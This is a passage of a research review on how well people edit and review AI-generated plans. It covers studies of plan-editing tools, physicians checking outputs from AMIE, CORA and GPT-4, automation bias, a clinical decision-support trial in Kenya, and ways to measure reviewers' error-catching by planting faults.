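| Saw the whole plan, revised the selected part | 66% | 88% | 38% |
| Saw and revised only the selected part | 55% | 90% | 13% |

When the model revised the whole plan, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average. Revising only a selected part left all the other steps unchanged, but the new part often didn't fit them. In a discharge plan, for example, a model that replaces one drug without access to the rest of the plan may leave in place a blood test that only the old drug required.

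The test gave the model exact instructions, which named the boxes to change when asking for a revision of the whole plan. Real users give vaguer instructions, so asking for a full revision may be riskier for them. Still, people seem to need to judge correctly how far to trust their editing tools, as well as the plan.

### Editing while the work is under way

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers edit an agent's plan inside the document where they keep their project notes. Planning and execution can alternate, so a user can run one step, check and correct the result, and then change the steps that follow. For example, if the agent's search misses an important paper, she can add it before the agent writes its summary. She can also assign any step to herself, and the agent waits when it reaches that step.

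In a laboratory study, 16 researchers in computer science and related fields used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both with the same GPT-4o agent. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. The ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly.

They also spent less of the session reading the agent's output with Cocoa (34%) than with the chat (54%), and more of it correcting that output or doing steps themselves (15% compared with 3%). Feng, Pu and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active involvement. That may be right, but people who read less may also miss more errors, and the study didn't count how many they caught.

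Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. In the laboratory, most participants had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. During the week, the seven kept more of the work for themselves, especially deep reading and strategic decisions. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's new idea, because nobody had done it before, "so I don't trust the agent". Deciding whether to trust the agent at each step is closer to calibrated trust than judging the whole plan at once, although nobody checked whether the agent would have failed at that last step. With the discharge plan, a physician could similarly compare the medicines herself and leave the appointments to the agent.

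Some agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to let users correct such an agent without starting again. Users can edit the steps, type an instruction, or draw on a screenshot, for example to mark the menu the agent should have opened. The system then proposes changes to the remaining steps and leaves the record of completed steps unchanged.

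After each correction, Plover also updates a list of "derived constraints", which summarises what it has inferred about the user's wishes. This could help an expert who finds it easier to correct a mistake than to state a rule in advance. If she moves a payment to after the phone call, the list might show that calls come before payments, and she could see whether that was the rule she meant. But Venkatesan and colleagues don't describe any mechanism that makes later plans follow the list, so it offers less protection than a hard rule in U-Define.

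To test how many failures such corrections could repair, they collected 38 computer tasks on which an agent using Claude 4.5 Sonnet had reportedly failed. Plover completed 12 without help. The first author then corrected it on the other 26. Of these, 17 succeeded and six improved to partial success, with about two corrections per task. Each correction usually took less than 30 seconds.

This repair rate is much higher than the online participants', but the person making the repairs had helped to build the system. Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper limit, not as what a typical user would achieve. Some of the 26 tasks might also have succeeded on another attempt without any correction, as the first 12 did. Six other people tried an early prototype. All found drawing on the screenshot more precise than words for pointing to a place on the screen, but several weren't sure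 how their marks would change the plan.

None of the newer systems has had a test like the one in Plan-Then-Execute, which compared people's trust in each plan with its quality.

| Study | People | Trust | Control | Quality of plans or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Then-Execute | 248 online participants | Questionnaire and a question about each plan: no improvement | Not rated | Editing lowered plan quality slightly |
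| Robot planner with rewriting | 30 online participants | Rating: no significant change | Not rated | Half of the plans were correct by design |
| AMBIPOM | 13 laboratory staff | Rose during sessions, while checking declined | Manual changes best matched what users intended | Slightly lower with the extra tools |
| Cocoa | 16 researchers, seven of them also for a week | Mentioned in interviews | Higher rating for steering | No significant difference in usefulness |
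| Plover | Six people tried a prototype, and the first author made the repairs | Not measured | Comments only | 23 of 26 failed tasks improved |

### When editing is worth the risk

Editing helps when the user can recognise the fault in a plan and the tool lets them make the edit that would fix it. In the currency task, users could have fixed the plan before execution, but few recognised the fault. Once the agent was running, even someone who noticed the missing trade could not add it. Plover's first author could recognise the faults and make the edits needed to fix them, and most of the failed tasks improved.

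The alarm task adds a third consideration, because people can also damage a sound plan. Let f be the share of plans that are flawed, r the chance that editing repairs a flawed plan, and d the chance that it spoils a sound one. If every wrong result is equally bad, editing improves the results overall when

f × r > (1 − f) × d, or f > d / (r + d)

With automatic execution, editing fixed 10% of the currency trades and spoiled about 20% of the alarms. At those rates of fixing flawed plans and spoiling sound ones, editing would do more good than harm only if more than two-thirds of all plans were flawed. This figure is only an illustration, because it comes from the two tasks in which editing had the clearest effects. For an expert who fixed 60% of flawed plans and spoiled 5% of sound ones, the threshold would be about 8%.

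This threshold matters more as models improve. If only 5% of plans are flawed, even that expert would do slightly more harm than good by editing every plan. She would do better to change a plan only when she can name the fault, unless the faults she repairs are much more serious than the ones she introduces. For example, the benefit of removing a dangerous drug from one plan outweighs the harm of making several appointments less convenient.

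Better tools could also help people notice mistakes in a plan. He and colleagues suggest showing the action that each step will trigger while the user is still editing. In the currency task, "buy euros" would then have appeared beside a step that was supposed to make two trades, and more people might have noticed that one was missing. He, Kim and colleagues propose that AMBIPOM preview each change and warn about steps that no longer fit together. An expert's stated rules can also help if the software rechecks the plan against them after every edit. A physician who accidentally deleted the pharmacist's check would then get a warning before the prescriptions went out.

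## How well do professionals catch errors in the plans they review?

Most of the people who edited plans in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment overlooked a missing currency trade, but they were members of the public. Physicians who review treatment plans might do better because they know the field. In several recent studies, physicians who reviewed or used a language model's work corrected many errors, but they also accepted convincing mistakes and sometimes made good drafts worse.

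Much of this research concerns diagnosis, and its results may not carry over to plans. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, while the best plan depends on the patient, so a reviewer can't judge a plan without knowing something about them. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 cm nodule in the upper part of a lung, which has a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy may suit a hospital patient who is unlikely to come back, but repeated scans may suit someone who doesn't have long to live.

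### Physicians who sign off an AI's consultations

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system of language models that interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that must not give patients a diagnosis or any advice about their own case. It asks about symptoms and history, while a separate component checks each message for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary. AMIE then writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

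A primary care physician reviews the case later, on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis or plan until the physician authorises it.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor played the same case three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote the same types of documents. Twenty physicians with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or AMIE had written them. Another 19 physicians graded the results.

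| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: correct condition listed first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Plan: share of the expected next steps included | 39% | 33% | 34% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Favourable overall rating after the review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

A language model, not a physician, graded the first two rows. AMIE led by a lot in diagnosis but only by a little in planning, and its plans left out most of the next steps the case writers expected.

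Despite the 93%, the graders considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, compared with 40% and 28% in the two human groups. They thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately in another 43% of AMIE's cases, and that there wasn't enough information in the remaining 7%.

That 43% is not a rate of missed errors, because it may include changes that the grader disliked as well as faults that the reviewer left in, and the two physicians may have just disagreed. Some reviewers also changed the wording for the patient, and others made the note clearer for billing, which a grader interested in the quality of care might not value.

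The reviewers' edits didn't reliably improve AMIE's diagnoses. They made the diagnoses better in 4 of its 60 cases and worse in 13. Edits helped more often with the human drafts, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the other group's. Vedadi and colleagues note that this difference could be regression toward the mean, because a very good draft has more room to get worse and a poor one has more room to improve.

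Edits didn't significantly improve AMIE's plans overall. They tended to make its choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. The reviewers saw a clinically important reason to change half of the plans, and they often added a test or a higher level of care. In one of AMIE's cases, for example, the note didn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital.

Reviewers did better with invented or misremembered facts, which they could check against the transcript. These errors were about as common in AMIE's notes as in human-written ones, and Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected them. Some of the errors could affect treatment. In one note, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

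Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of AMIE's cases than conducting a full text consultation, but the consultation time comes from an earlier study. AMIE's notes were longer than those written by humans and took slightly longer to review. Physicians found the reviewing and editing demanding.

Vedadi and colleagues, all but one of whom worked for Google or its sister company DeepMind, acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce real clinical practice. Neither the clinicians nor the reviewers were trained for this unusual way of working, so the study probably understates their ability. The reviewers also couldn't ask a patient a quick question, and several said in interviews that they needed more flexible ways to contact patients or escalate care. A physician with access to a real patient might catch errors that these reviewers couldn't.

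### Convincing evidence for a wrong answer

A reviewer who can't check everything may rely on the sources an AI cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether this helps. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a question, then answers it with Meta's Llama-4 Scout model and cites the passages it used.

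Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis or treatment. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

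Accuracy alone doesn't show how well people use advice, so Chanda and colleagues also used two measures that look only at cases where the advice could make a difference:

- adoption of correct advice = cases where the physician switched to the right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right
- resistance to wrong advice = cases where the physician kept her right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

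In an invented example, a physician answers 100 questions. On 20 of them she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer on 15, so her adoption rate is 75%. On another ten she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on four, so her resistance rate is 40%. She gains 15 right answers and loses six, so her accuracy rises by nine percentage points even though she followed most of the wrong advice.

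In the actual study, both rates were about 64%, but they depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it covers the right disease and the right drug but lacks the evidence that settles the question. A payment plan could mislead an accountant in the same way by citing a genuine contract with the supplier that doesn't mention the new bank account.

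Trusting the citations was still reasonable on average. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. In the cases in the table where physicians saw support, they gained 93 right answers and lost 15. If they had always followed CORA in those cases, they would have gained another 28 and lost another eight, so judged by accuracy alone, they relied on it too little. But always following it in those cases would have been worse for patients if each additional wrong answer did more than 3.5 times as much harm as each additional right answer did good.

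The results for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, after they had seen it. Those already inclined to accept the answer may have seen support more readily, so the study can't show that the citations caused the change. The study also used exam questions with one right option rather than plans. A plan can contain several errors, and the reviewer has to notice them without a list of alternatives.

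### Automation bias under time pressure

One form of automation bias is abandoning a right judgment because of a wrong suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with suggestions from an AI that was not a language model. They had limited time for half of the images.

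The AI's suggestions improved the experts' estimates overall, but wrong suggestions also overturned correct estimates, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't raise this rate, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less.

The two studies count differently, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the results for CORA, which look much worse. CORA's wrong advice led physicians to give up 17 right answers, which is 35% of the 48 cases in which this could have happened but only 2% of all 736 decisions. A hospital that sees a low rate of automation bias in a product's documentation should therefore ask what the rate is a percentage of.

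### Does an LLM help physicians plan?

Goh and colleagues' trial is a more direct test of planning, although physicians used the model as an assistant and didn't review a finished plan. The 92 physicians worked through up to five cases in an hour and answered open questions, such as what to do about an unexpected lung nodule. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, and the rest had only those resources. Experts had written a scoring guide for each case that gave credit for a range of reasonable answers.

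An earlier trial by Goh's group tested 50 physicians on diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the trial's results. The table shows median scores for the diagnosis trial and average scores for the planning trial.

| | Usual resources | With GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trial on planning, all questions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
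| – questions about management decisions | 33.4% | 40.5% | – |
| – questions about diagnosis | 45.8% | 56.8% | – |

GPT-4 significantly helped physicians in the trial on planning but not in the trial on diagnosis. This contrast doesn't show that a language model is a better assistant for planning, because within the planning trial, scores rose more on the questions about diagnosis than on those about management. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, also warns that differences in the tasks, scoring or use of the model could explain the contrast.

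The planning trial provides little evidence about whether physicians catch a model's errors, because the scoring guides gave points for good answers and deducted none for bad ones. A physician who copied nine sensible suggestions and one dangerous one from GPT-4 would have scored the same as one who left out the dangerous one. Longer answers also had more chances to earn points, and language models tend to write long ones. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes more on each case, which Goh and colleagues suggest may have encouraged them to think about the patient's circumstances.

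Physicians with GPT-4 did not score higher than GPT-4 alone in either trial. Physicians with CORA did not outperform CORA alone either. They were right in 82.6% of the decisions, while the study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5%. If reviewers don't make the model's decisions more accurate, a hospital might ask why it needs them.

These tests leave out much of what a reviewer contributes. The written case contains all the facts, so the model and the physician have the same information about the patient. In the discharge plan described earlier, the physician may know that the ward stopped the diuretic even though nobody recorded it. The tests don't measure this kind of knowledge. But they also leave out interruptions, fatigue and long queues, which make it harder to review a plan properly.

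### When the software checks the clinician

At a group of clinics in Kenya, clinical officers write the plans and a language model checks them. The officers have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. According to Michigan Public (2026), a tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the notes and plans they type and warns them about possible mistakes. One officer, Njeri, says it helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

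*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. But the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial doesn't show that the tool prevented any failures, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

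Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. When officers had the tool, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of almost the same tool, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to OpenAI, which helped to run the study. That study didn't randomise individual patients and found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

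The trial also shows how clinicians respond when software flags a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most severe warnings, and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases.

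Most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved too little reliance on the advice. At most 82 concerned advice that the experts didn't rate as safe, and in at most 195 the officer followed the advice fully. That leaves at least 439 in which an officer ignored some or all of a good recommendation. An officer may have had a reason that isn't in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

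### Finance professionals who can override an AI

The evidence from finance is less direct. Citigroup's $444 billion order shows that a professional can dismiss a correct warning, but it is a single case, and the trader had typed the order personally. People may be either more or less critical of their own work than of a machine's.

The finance professionals who graded spreadsheets in FrontierFinance found serious faults, including invented figures and hidden rows. They had a detailed scoring guide and grading was their whole task, so an analyst with an hour left before a meeting might find fewer. The scores also rate only the spreadsheets, so they don't show how many faults the graders missed.

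CredWise, the prototype for assessing loan applicants, leaves every decision to a human reviewer, but none of Tiwari's research questions involves testing a reviewer. He evaluated the predictions of loan default, the search of lending policies, the database queries and the routing of requests. He tested the combined report that a reviewer would read by generating one for a single applicant and checking that all the parts were present and valid.

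For loans issued in 2018, the scores he reports imply that the model failed to mark about 35% of the borrowers who later defaulted. A loan officer who looked closely only at marked applicants would miss all of these defaulters. Most of the marks, as noted earlier, are false alarms, which she would also need to override.

None of these three cases tests whether a loan officer, adviser or auditor would override a bad plan written by an LLM. The studies of physicians give some reason to expect similar problems in finance, because finance professionals also work under time pressure and can't check every source. But those studies can't show how often finance professionals would catch errors, because the errors, incentives and documents are different.

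Lenders would also find it hard to measure adoption and resistance. If an officer accepts the AI's advice to refuse a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Even when a loan is approved, lenders may wait years to find out. Payment plans are easier to study because someone can check on the same day whether the right person approved payment of the right amount to the right account.

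### Remedies for weak review

A reviewer could write down her own decision before she sees the AI's. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed to have support. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the physicians might have done even worse without this step. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year that did compare the two orders, with AI giving either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. Both orders led to better results than conventional resources, but working with the AI did not prove better than using the AI alone.

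Deciding first also leaves a record of each disagreement. If a physician writes "no diuretic" before opening the discharge plan, software can highlight any diuretic in the draft and prompt her to explain a change of mind. She would need to record only two or three decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, since writing a whole plan would cancel out the time the model saved her.

Software can also list the rules a plan breaks before showing the plan, which two of the experts who used U-Define wanted. The closest evidence comes from Kenya, where the tool is meant to interrupt only when there may be an error. Recorded plans improved, but the officers responded poorly to red alerts, so pointing out a problem doesn't guarantee a good decision.

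Explanations are a less promising remedy. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system could show whether a source proves the answer or only discusses the same subject, and require a check before anyone changes an answer, but they haven't tested either idea.

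A hospital or firm could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. In an invented example, a firm plants one error in each of 20 payment plans over several weeks, and its accountant finds 14, or 70%. If she also finds 21 real errors in that time, there were probably about 30, and she missed about nine. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. With only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%.

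The planted faults should therefore resemble real ones, including omissions and plausible but irrelevant sources. A firm also has to make sure a planted fault can't take effect if the reviewer misses it. The payment system could hold those 20 plans until someone restores the correct versions. In a hospital, where a delay might harm the patient, using copies of old cases would be safer.

Limits on workload address a different cause of weak review. In the AMIE study, a review took about 60% as long as a consultation, so a physician who could hold 15 text consultations in a shift could review 25 cases instead. If a hospital uses all the saved time for more patients, she makes ten more decisions per shift, each about a patient she hasn't spoken to. Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that her errors would also become larger if she had to hurry.

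Neither study shows how many plans a person can review well in an hour, and the number surely differs between a routine blood test and a course of chemotherapy. A hospital could find its own limit by planting errors in plans and comparing the share that reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift, or on quiet and busy days. If a pharmacist catches 80% in the morning and 50% in the evening, the hospital could move the riskiest plans to the morning or add a second reviewer for them in the evening.
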